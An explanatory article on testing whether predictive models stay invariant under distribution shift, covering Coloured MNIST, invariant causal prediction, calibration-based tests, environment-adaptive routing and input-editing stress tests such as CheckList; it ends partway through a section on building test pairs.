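# Testing whether predictors are invariant under distribution shift, and routing inputs to specialised submodels

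## What is an invariant predictor, and what is the alternative?

A predictive model takes an input, such as a chest X-ray or a product review, and guesses its label, such as a diagnosis or a star rating. Developers fit the model to labelled examples, then use it to predict the labels of new ones, which often come from another hospital, a later year or a different website. An invariant predictor is a model whose output keeps the same relationship to the label across such changes. For example, if it gives two patients the same risk score, they are equally likely to be ill, even if they attended different hospitals.

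Many accurate models lack this property, and researchers have responded with two strategies. One is to find the patterns that hold in every setting and build a single model on those alone. The other is to keep the patterns that hold only in some settings, work out which setting the current data come from, and use a submodel suited to it.

### Environments and distribution shift

An environment is a setting whose data all come from one probability distribution. Examples include a hospital, a camera, a month or an experimental condition. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) defines a distribution shift as a difference in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of the input X and the label Y, between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

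The analyst partly decides where one environment ends and the next begins, and it is easy to lose the information about which environment the data came from. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular benchmark built from that collection, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object that shuffling destroys the evidence of what stays stable across writers.

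A joint distribution can shift in more than one way. In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then have to recognise them in paintings. The inputs look different, but the correct label for a picture of a chair is still "chair".

Sometimes the label frequencies change. Liu and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that is trained on data from a period when the disease is rare, then used by doctors when it is common. The disease looks the same on examination, so P(X | Y) is fixed, but the probability that a patient with a given finding has pneumonia changes. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of people with pneumonia and 20% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has a 17% chance of having pneumonia when 5% of patients have it, and a 63%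 chance when 30% do.

The most troublesome shifts directly change the relation between input and label. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a real example. A model that used records of hospitalised patients to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to people with asthma. The association held in those records because the hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and they died less often. But the purpose of the project was triage, deciding which patients to admit. Patients at that stage have had no intensive care, so a model that marks asthmatics as low-risk would be dangerously wrong about them.

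The inputs and the relation between input and label can also change at the same time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) explicitly allows for this, and proposes a training method that pushes errors in different environments towards equality.

The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Developers pool the training examples from all environments and choose the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how bad it is to predict f(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. The formula has no term for the environment, so the model can use any feature that lowers the average. This includes spurious features, which predict the label in the training data through an association that can change or vanish elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give a thought experiment about classifying cows and camels. Most photographs of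 cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

### The Coloured MNIST example

Arjovsky and colleagues also built Coloured MNIST, a small dataset whose spurious feature they control exactly. It has since become a standard example, and its arithmetic takes no more than a page.

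They started with the MNIST digits and gave each image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped each label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then coloured each image to match its final label (red for 1, green for 0), but swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

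A model that uses only the digit's shape is therefore right 75% of the time in all three environments. A model that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85% if the two are the same size. In the test environment, it is right 10% of the time.

If no labels were flipped, shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could minimise training error by using it. With the flips, shape is right on only 75% of the pooled training images, while colour is right on 85%. Combining the two doesn't improve accuracy, because colour is more likely to be right when they disagree. Colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of images, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. The most accurate rule on the training distribution therefore ignores shape.

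The trained networks' results were close to these figures. Under ERM, accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The excess over 85% in training presumably comes from memorising individual images, and the test accuracy above 10% suggests that shape had some influence. ERM on greyscale versions of the same images, which have no colour to exploit, gave 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

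Whether the shape rule is better depends on the mix of future images. If fewer than about 13% came from the reversed environment and the rest resembled the training data, the colour rule would still win, because its average accuracy would be at least 85% − 75% × 0.13, which is just over 75%. Subbaswamy and colleagues analyse the general form of this trade-off, in which stable predictors protect against the worst environment but unstable ones can do better in the average environment.

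### Three requirements that go by similar names

Writers use "invariant" and its relatives for several demands on a model, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

A predictor is invariant if P(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every environment, where Y is the label and Φ(X) is whatever the model uses to predict it. Φ(X) can be a subset of the measured variables, the features inside a network, or the final score. Arjovsky and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires a single classifier on top of Φ(X) to be optimal in every environment. For the common loss functions, this means that the average label given Φ(X) must be the same across environments, but the noise around it may vary. The two definitions are equivalent for binary labels.

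Equal error requires the expected loss to be the same in every environment. When the environments are groups of people, Liu and colleagues call this risk parity, and they define it separately from the requirement that a given score mean the same thing in each group.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance in terms of single inputs. Z is an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z been z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment.

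In the original Coloured MNIST, the shape rule meets all of these requirements and the colour rule meets none. With small changes to the dataset, a rule can meet some requirements and fail others. In the table below, low digits are 0 to 4 and high digits are 5 to 9. Each group makes up half of the images unless the row gives a different mix. A wrong label is one that contradicts the digit.

| Dataset | What the rule uses | Same relation to the label in every environment? | Equal error? | Same prediction after recolouring? |
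|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shape | Yes | Yes: 25% | Yes |
| Original | Colour | No | No: 20%, 10%, 90% | No |
| Colour matches the label 80% of the time in every environment | Colour | Yes | Yes: 20% | No |
| 25% of labels are wrong in one environment, 40% in another | Shape | No | No: 25%, 40% | Yes |
| 10% of labels are wrong for even digits and 40% for odd ones; one environment is nine-tenths even, the other nine-tenths odd | The exact digit | Yes | No: 13%, 37% | Yes |
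| 40% of low digits have wrong labels in one environment, 40% of high digits in the other | Shape | No | Yes: 20% | Yes |

The row with even and odd digits matters most in practice. Nothing is wrong with the model there. Each digit implies the same thing about the label in every environment, but one environment contains more of the hard cases, as a specialist hospital might. Forcing the errors to match would make the model worse in the environment with easier cases. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its own method cannot distinguish a badly fitted model from inherently noisy data, and so can produce equally bad predictions everywhere. The same paper proves that equal error can be enough to identify the causes of the label under certain conditions. Requiring equal error therefore has some justification, though it is different from requiring that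 inputs imply the same thing about the label in every environment.

The row where colour matches the label 80% of the time in every environment shows why comparing environments cannot replace altering inputs. The colour rule looks stable across all the collected data, but repainting a digit changes its prediction. Veitch and colleagues stress that the attribute and the environment are different kinds of variable. In their review data, the attribute might be the star rating and the environment the website that published the review, and the prediction doesn't need to stay the same under a hypothetical change of website.

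A useless model can also satisfy an invariance requirement. A model that returns the same answer for every image passes the recolouring check, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that a regression on no features is invariant but has little predictive power. The aim is therefore always invariance together with accuracy. Invariance also holds only with respect to some set of environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) distinguishes features whose relation to the label is the same in all the *observed* environments from features for which it is the same in every environment that the underlying causal process could produce. Data can provide evidence of the first kind of invariance, but establishing the second requires an assumption about how the data arise.

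### Using the environment instead of ignoring it

The shape rule sacrifices some accuracy by ignoring colour. In the test environment of Coloured MNIST, colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, so predicting the opposite label would be right 90% of the time. A system that used the right colour rule for each environment would score 80%, 90% and 90%, while the shape rule scores 75% in all three.

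The alternative strategy uses several submodels, or experts, and a component called a router that selects which of them should handle the current input. A less drastic version changes only which variables go into the prediction. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) proposes such a method for cases where some causes of the outcome are unobserved and another variable serves as a stand-in. The stand-in improves predictions as long as its link to the unobserved cause holds, but can harm them once that link breaks, so the method determines separately for each environment whether to include it.

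Salaudeen and Koyejo's training scheme includes both options. It fits one shared predictor and a separate predictor for each training environment, which can use whatever works there. At test time, they keep only the shared predictor. An adaptive system would keep the others and try to choose among them.

The strategies require different information at different times. To learn invariance across environments, developers need labelled training data from at least two environments and a record of which environment each example came from. The spurious association must differ in strength between environments, but it need not reverse. In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. That difference is a sign that colour is unstable, even though neither environment has colour usually pointing to the wrong label. Once the model is in use,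 it doesn't need information about which environment an input comes from.

Counterfactual invariance requires data from only one environment, as Veitch and colleagues point out, but someone has to name the irrelevant attribute beforehand. Without altered copies of the inputs, their training method also requires a measurement of the attribute, or a proxy for it, and knowledge of whether the input causes the label or the reverse.

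An adaptive system needs information at the moment of use, which can come from unlabelled inputs. Zuo and Wang's method uses summaries of a batch of them, such as variances and correlations. This could work on Coloured MNIST. Half of the images are red in every environment, so counting red images does not help to identify the environment. But colour and shape point to the same label in 65% of images in the first training environment, 70% in the second and only 30% in the test environment. A system that can already recognise the digits could therefore tell the test environment from the training ones using a few hundred unlabelled images. A single image would not be enough, because one in which colour and shape disagree is only about twice as likely to come from the test environment as from the first training environment.

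Recognising the new environment is not enough to determine how to predict there. Colour is the better clue in both training environments, so the training data contain no example where ignoring it, let alone reversing it, would have been right. Zuo and Wang therefore require some training environments in which the shift disrupts the useful association. They also show that no summary of the inputs is enough to handle some shifts, because two changes may look identical in the unlabelled data but require the predictor to use different variables.

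## How do you test whether a relationship holds across environments?

With labelled data from at least two environments, an analyst can check whether the distribution of the label given a set of features is the same in each. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this check into a procedure for finding the direct causes of an outcome Y, called invariant causal prediction. The procedure relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change but the mechanism that produces Y does not. Other sets of predictors may or may not have this property.

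### Invariant causal prediction

The data consist of an outcome Y and p candidate predictors, recorded in several environments. For each subset S of the predictors, the null hypothesis is that a single linear model fits everywhere. Formally, there are coefficients γ, equal to zero for every variable outside S, and a noise distribution F, such that in every environment e

Yᵉ = Xᵉγ + εᵉ, where εᵉ has distribution F and is independent of the variables in S.

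(There is also an intercept, which I leave out of the formula.) The predictors themselves can have any distribution in any environment. For the empty set, the hypothesis is simply that Y has the same distribution everywhere. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Test the hypothesis for each of the 2ᵖ subsets at level α, say 5%.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output the variables that appear in every subset kept, which is the intersection of those subsets.

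The last step is needed because several subsets can pass, and the data don't show which of them contains exactly the causes. A variable that appears in all of them must be one of the causes.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let S* be a set for which the null hypothesis is true, such as the direct causes of Y. A valid test rejects S* with probability at most α. If it accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection always lies inside each of its members. Hence

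P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α.

Testing every subset of 10 predictors takes 1,024 tests, but the analyst can run each at the 5% level without the usual correction for multiple testing, because only rejecting S* can break the guarantee. Wrongly accepting a subset adds another set to the intersection, which can remove variables from the output but never add any. Wrongly rejecting a subset other than S* may leave more variables in the output, but they all still belong to S*. The analyst does need a correction when the test of one subset involves several comparisons between environments, or when they repeat the whole search for many different outcomes.

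The analyst doesn't need to know which predictors differ between environments, or why. The main requirement is that the environment does not directly affect Y. The analyst can even create environments by splitting one dataset on a variable, as long as Y does not influence that variable. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils to find which attributes explain who later earned a bachelor's degree. They put pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college in one environment and the rest in the other. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the test. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero across all 1,565 subsets.

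The number of subsets doubles with each new predictor, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Analysts can limit the size of the subsets or first screen out weak predictors, but the guarantee then also requires that the screening kept all the true causes.

### Two tests for a single subset

The procedure works with any valid test of the null hypothesis. Peters and colleagues give two.

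The first adapts the Chow test, which econometricians use to check whether two regressions have the same coefficients. For each environment e, fit an ordinary least-squares regression to the data from all the *other* environments, use it to predict Y in e, and put the prediction errors in a vector D. The test statistic is

Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D / (σ̂² nₑ), with Σ = I + Xₑ(X₋ₑᵀX₋ₑ)⁻¹Xₑᵀ.

Here nₑ and n₋ₑ are the numbers of observations in e and in the other environments combined, Xₑ and X₋ₑ hold the corresponding values of the predictors in S, and σ̂² is the noise variance estimated from the other environments. In Σ, the identity matrix I accounts for noise in e, and the second term accounts for error in the estimated coefficients. If the hypothesis is true and the noise is Gaussian, the statistic follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, so it should be close to 1. The analyst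 rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments.

The second test is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments. For each environment, a t-test checks whether the mean residual differs from the mean in the other environments, and an F-test does the same for the variance. The method corrects both p-values for the number of environments, then doubles the smaller one. The test is only approximate because it ignores the error in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression.

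### A worked example

Suppose Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and W = Y + separate noise. X causes Y, and Y causes W. All variables have mean zero. In environment 1, X and the noise in W both have variance 1. In environment 2, both have variance 4.

The slope of Y on X is 1 in both environments. The slope of Y on W is Var(Y)/Var(W), which is 2/3 in environment 1 and 5/9 in environment 2. The table gives the best linear prediction from each subset.

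| Subset | Coefficients in environment 1 | Coefficients in environment 2 | Residual variance in environment 1 | Residual variance in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 |
| {X} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {W} | 2/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 20/9 |
| {X, W} | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Only {X} is invariant, so with enough data the procedure outputs X. Using both variables gives the smallest errors in each environment, but the best weights differ between environments. A model with the weights from environment 1 has an error variance of 1.25 in environment 2, which is worse than using X alone.

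If X is instead left unshifted, its variance is 1 in both environments and only the noise in W changes. The subset {X} still passes, and both subsets containing W fail. But Y now has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes too. The intersection of {X} and the empty set is empty, so the method returns no predictors.

An invariant predictor may still exist when the output is empty. Here, {X} is still on the list of accepted subsets, and someone who only wants a stable predictor could choose the most accurate subset on that list. The guarantee doesn't cover this choice, though, because the test may have accepted a subset by mistake. The output is also empty when the test rejects every subset, so it helps to look at the accepted subsets as well as their intersection.

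Whether a test can identify all the causes of Y depends on how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models, separate interventions that change the mean or variance of each predictor are enough. Sometimes a single intervention on one well-placed cause is enough. However, effects can cancel, as in their example where Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise. One experiment fixes X₂ at zero, its usual average, and another does the same to X₃. If the noise terms in X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test even though the experiments manipulated both causes.

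The output also depends on sample size. In the original version of the example, where both variances change, the residual test at the 5% level will usually fail to reject {X, W} with 100 observations per environment, because the residual variances under the pooled regression are only about 0.59 and 0.84. The output is still {X}, the intersection of {X} and {X, W}. With 20 observations per environment, the test will usually also fail to detect the difference between variances of 2 and 5, so the empty set passes and the output is empty.

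### Unobserved causes

An unobserved cause of Y is harmless if it is unrelated to the predictors and has the same distribution in every environment, because it is then part of the noise. It becomes a problem when it also influences a predictor.

Suppose sicker patients get higher doses of a drug, and both the dose X and the severity of the illness U worsen side effects Y, so that Y = X + U + noise. The hospitals don't record U. At hospital A, X = U + noise, while hospital B gives everyone two units more. Let U and the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. A patient on a dose of 2 then has an expected severity of 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B, so the expected value of Y is 3 at A and 2 at B. The set {X} therefore fails the test, even though X causes Y. The empty set also fails, because side effects are worse on average at B. No subset passes, so the method returns nothing.

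*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure with causal graphs. If the environment and a hidden variable both affect a feature, and the hidden variable also affects the outcome, then no set containing that feature is invariant.

Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis for such cases, which requires Y − Xγ to have the same distribution in every environment but not to be independent of X. In the drug example, this holds only for γ = 1, the true effect of the dose. The weaker hypothesis is computationally harder to test because ordinary regression no longer finds γ, and the running time of a brute-force search grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

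If an analyst uses the original method despite hidden variables, the output is usually empty. A set containing non-causes can also pass. Peters and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the output then still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y and none of its effects, with probability at least 1 − α.

### The gene experiment

In *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2018) call the long-standing scepticism about automated causal discovery justifiable, because analysts usually can't tell from the data at hand whether to trust the output. They therefore welcome the conservative behaviour of the method they discuss.

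Peters and colleagues had a rare opportunity to check their predictions using a yeast dataset. It gave the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To test whether gene A affects gene B, they could run the method without the strain that lacked A, then check B's activity in that strain. They counted a prediction as correct if B's activity fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its ordinary range. By this criterion, 9.2% of random guesses would be correct.

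To keep the computation manageable, they divided the deletion strains into three groups and made predictions about each group from the other two. They also left out any strain in which the target gene was missing. For each target, they preselected ten candidate causes, tested subsets of up to three, and kept only results that identified a single cause. They set α at 0.01 and divided it by 1,479. To guard against badly fitting models, they made predictions for a target only if at least one subset had a p-value above 0.1.

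Six of the residual test's eight predictions were correct. None of four rival methods got more than two right among its eight top-ranked predictions. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand tries, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The exact success rate is less certain, because five of eight predictions were correct with a different method of preselection, and nine of 21 were correct when the researchers relaxed the requirement on model fit.

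Two errors in eight is also more than expected under the guarantee, since the settings were meant to keep the chance of even one false discovery at about 1%. Either some of the assumptions failed or some true effects failed the criterion. Peters and colleagues list hidden variables, nonlinear effects and side effects of the deletions among the possible reasons. The criterion is also lenient in counting indirect effects as correct, since the method is meant to find direct ones.

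The guarantee held in simulations that satisfied the assumptions. Across 100 settings, the method wrongly identified a variable as a cause at most about 5% of the time, while every competing method had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise.

### Other kinds of outcome

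The linear model is assumed for convenience. The general hypothesis is that P(Y | X_S = x) is the same in every environment for every x, where X_S stands for the variables in S. If the noise is additive, one can fit a flexible regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals across environments as before.

Without any such assumption, the analyst must test whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that when X_S includes a continuous variable, no test can keep its false-alarm rate at α for all distributions and still have useful power. Intuitively, the analyst rarely sees the same value of x twice, so must assume something about how Y behaves between neighbouring values.

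Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, make that assumption by choosing a family of regression models for Y. The family covers yes/no outcomes, ordered categories, counts and survival times. For a yes/no outcome and two environments coded 0 and 1, their main test works as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression of Y on X_S, and compute the residuals y − P̂(Y = 1 | x).
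2. Predict the environment from X_S with a flexible method such as a random forest, and compute the residuals e − P̂(E = 1 | x).
3. Test whether the two sets of residuals are correlated.

If the predictors X_S are invariant, knowing the environment can't help predict Y once X_S is known, so the residuals from predicting Y with X_S should be uncorrelated with the environment. In one simulated example, X₁ causes Y, while Y and the environment both affect X₂. A model using both variables predicts Y better than one using X₁ alone, but only {X₁} gives residuals that are uncorrelated with the environment.

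A simpler alternative is to add the environment to the regression as an extra predictor and test whether its coefficients are zero. This Wald test performs well when the model is right, but it rejects true subsets too often when the model is slightly wrong, for example when it omits a nonlinear effect. False rejections are the more serious error for invariant causal prediction, because its guarantee depends on not rejecting S*.

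Kook and colleagues applied both tests to SUPPORT2, a dataset of 9,105 critically ill adults in hospital, of whom 68.1% died during a follow-up of up to five and a half years. The outcome was survival time, and the environment was the number of other diseases each patient had. The model with all eight predictors was clearly not invariant (p < 0.0001). Both tests output age and cancer status as causes of survival time. A predictor's p-value is the largest p-value of any subset that leaves it out. For age it was 0.003 with the residual test, so every subset without age clearly failed. Sex, race, diabetes, dementia, coma score and disease group had p-values between 0.16 and 0.24.

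Age and cancer are plausible answers, but the choice of environment is open to doubt. If other diseases directly shorten survival, which seems likely, no subset should be invariant, and a powerful enough test would reject them all. Kook and colleagues acknowledge that the output should then be empty. Some subsets may have passed only because the test lacked the power to reject them.

They also report trying the method on about ten real datasets. Depending on the choice of environment, often either every subset passed or none did, and the output is empty in both cases.

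### Imitating a shift by resampling

An analyst may have no data from the environment of interest but know how it will differ. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) proposes drawing a weighted sample from the existing data that resembles a sample from the new environment, then applying an ordinary test to it. The weight of an observation x is proportional to p(x)/q(x), where p is its density in the new environment and q its density in the existing data. If 10% of current patients are over 80 and the new hospital expects 40%, each patient over 80 gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each younger patient gets 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67.

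Resampling can be used to compare two finished models under covariate shift. A weighted average is enough for a measure such as mean squared error, but resampling also works for measures that depend on the whole sample at once, such as the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one). The comparison assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same, so it cannot show whether that relationship will change.

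Resampling can also create a second environment for invariant causal prediction. If the analyst knows how one predictor depends on its own causes, perhaps because an experimenter randomised it, weighted resampling can imitate an intervention on that predictor. The original and resampled data then serve as the two environments.

A third use arises when past decisions affected the outcome. Suppose doctors chose treatments using a measurement that varies between hospitals. The relationship between the features and the outcome can then differ between hospitals because the treatments did, even if it would otherwise be invariant. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore test invariance on data resampled to look as if the doctors had ignored that measurement.

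Thams and colleagues prove that the combined procedure keeps the original test's false-alarm rate in large samples under two conditions. First, the size of the resample must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of observations, so the test discards most of the data and loses much of its power. Second, the squared weights must have a finite average, which limits how large a shift the resample can imitate. For a Gaussian X with variance 1, this second condition holds only if the target variance is below 2. In the earlier example, X had variance 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2, so resampled data from environment 1 could not reliably stand in for environment 2.

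### Testing a finished model

If you already have a model, even one whose inner workings you can't inspect, you can treat its score f(X) as a single feature and test whether P(Y | f(X)) is the same in every environment. You then don't need to search over subsets of features.

For a yes/no label, invariance is closely related to calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, 90% are positive, and likewise for every other score. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that a model calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, a single rescaling of an invariant model's scores will make it calibrated in every environment. So if a score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of illness at every hospital, the model is overconfident but stable. If it means 85% at one hospital and 95% at another,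 the model may be using a spurious feature.

The test groups labelled examples not used in training by score, then compares the share of positive labels in each group between environments. Comparing only the average residual in each environment can miss differences, because errors in different score groups can cancel. For example, a model for Coloured MNIST that learns only the colour rule might give red images a probability of 0.85 of having label 1 and green images 0.15. It is perfectly calibrated on the pooled training data. In the first environment, the true frequencies are 0.80 and 0.20, so the average residual is −0.05 for red images and +0.05 for green ones. Half of the images are red, so the overall average is zero. The second environment has the opposite errors, which also average to zero. Within each score group, however, the share of positive labels differs by 10 percentage points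 between the environments.

For a numerical outcome, the analyst can compare both the mean and the variance of the residuals across environments at similar predicted values. Comparing the overall variance is misleading for yes/no labels, because a residual's variance depends on the probability of a yes. An environment with more borderline cases will have a larger variance even if the model is invariant.

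A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on Coloured MNIST, using three training methods and varied settings, and computed this error in each training environment. The average error across those environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the reversed test environment. This is strong evidence that the measure can detect a spurious feature, although Coloured MNIST is a favourable case because it has one spurious feature whose strength visibly differs between the training environments.

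They also tried correcting trained models on more realistic data. One task was recognising tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. They passed an ERM model's scores through a non-decreasing function, chosen to minimise the squared error in the worst training environment. Average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 71.2%, though accuracy varied widely between training runs. A non-decreasing function can't reverse the order of any two scores, so the gain must come from a better threshold between tumour and healthy tissue. The model could still have been relying on the same features as before.

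Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier calibrated in every environment ignores all spurious features if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features. The result assumes Gaussian data and unlimited data from each environment, and it excludes degenerate cases. With 50 spurious features, it requires more than 100 environments, and few datasets have close to that many. Wald and colleagues regard their theorems as motivation for their method more than a full justification of it.

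Passing an invariance test means only that the test found no difference between the environments tested. A spurious feature that is equally reliable in all of those environments will go undetected, however much data you collect from them.

A model may also pass the test because the sample is small. Suppose each of two hospitals has 40 patients with scores near 0.9, of whom 34 are ill at the first and 38 at the second. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23, so the test does not reject invariance. With 400 patients each and the same proportions, the interval would be about 6 to 14, and the test would reject it. In invariant causal prediction, wrongly accepting a subset of predictors can only shorten the list of causes. But when the test is used to decide whether to deploy a particular model, wrongly accepting the model means deploying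 an unstable one.

Very large samples create the reverse problem. With 40,000 patients in each group, the test would reject over a difference of one percentage point, which may not matter. It is more useful to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

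## How do you test a model by changing its inputs?

Editing the inputs can often expose a spurious feature that comparisons between environments miss. A stress test changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. It directly checks the property that Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance, at least for the edits the tester is able to make. The procedure has four steps:

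1. Name an attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as the applicant's name on a loan application.
2. Make a copy of each input in which only that attribute is different.
3. Run the model on both versions.
4. Compute the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the predicted label changes, and the mean change in predicted probability.

For N pairs of an original xᵢ and an altered copy xᵢ′, these are

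flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)] and mean change = (1/N) Σ (p(xᵢ′) − p(xᵢ)),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of one chosen label, such as "approve". Neither formula contains the true label, so unlabelled inputs will do.

It helps to report both how often the label flips and how much the predicted probability changes, because a small change can flip the label (51% to 49%) and a large one can leave it the same (95% to 55%). The mean change shows whether an edit pushes predictions in one direction, but it is zero if the edit raises half of the probabilities by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20, so the mean absolute change is worth computing too.

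### Edits that should and should not change the answer

Because a constant model has a flip rate of zero, a tester also needs edits that should change the answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models that uses both kinds of edit. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional tests make changes with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. CheckList also has minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple labelled examples that isolate one skill, such as understanding negation.

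The researchers ran these tests on commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They counted an invariance test as failed only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, which excludes label changes caused by trivial shifts in probability. The table gives the failure rates.

| Test | Correct behaviour | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
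|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | No change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Replace a person's name | No change | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a random web link or username | No change | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | Score does not rise by more than 0.1 | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

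Microsoft's model did best on the edits but got all the negation sentences wrong. Its developers had already tested it extensively, but in a five-hour session with CheckList they found many bugs they hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's templates and list of skills found an average of 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those with no help.

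In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually to change the correct label. Each original and its altered versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every example in it right.

Accuracy fell on all ten datasets. A BERT model (a pretrained language model from 2018) scored 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the altered ones, and was consistent on 77.8% of sets. On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about a passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Added difficulty does not fully explain the drops, because on the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

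The clearest case was a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but changing it to "with great urgency" makes it belong to "demanded". The program was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the altered ones, but on both versions of only 17.3% of pairs. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs. The shortfall suggests that it often made the same choice for both versions, whatever followed "with", and so was right on one of them by luck.

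Gardner and colleagues stress that these tests can only reveal faults. A model with a perfect score could still be wrong on edits that nobody tried.

### Building the pairs

The quickest way to make many test cases is to fill in a template. A tester can turn "I didn't love the food" into a template by replacing the negation, the verb and the noun with slots, then fill the slots with every combination from three word lists. The resulting sentences tend to be short and alike, and some are odd, such as CheckList's "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." A failure on such a sentence is a real failure, but the failure rate is a poor guide to how often customers will encounter one.

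Substituting words in real text keeps most of it natural, but a program that replaces "Paris" with "Denver" will also turn "Paris Hilton" into "Denver Hilton". Some substitutions also change the correct answer. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether language models rate emergency patients differently when the patient's gender changes. They excluded obstetric cases from the study and left 22 other sex-linked cases out of the paired comparison, because these cases would have made no medical sense with the gender changed.

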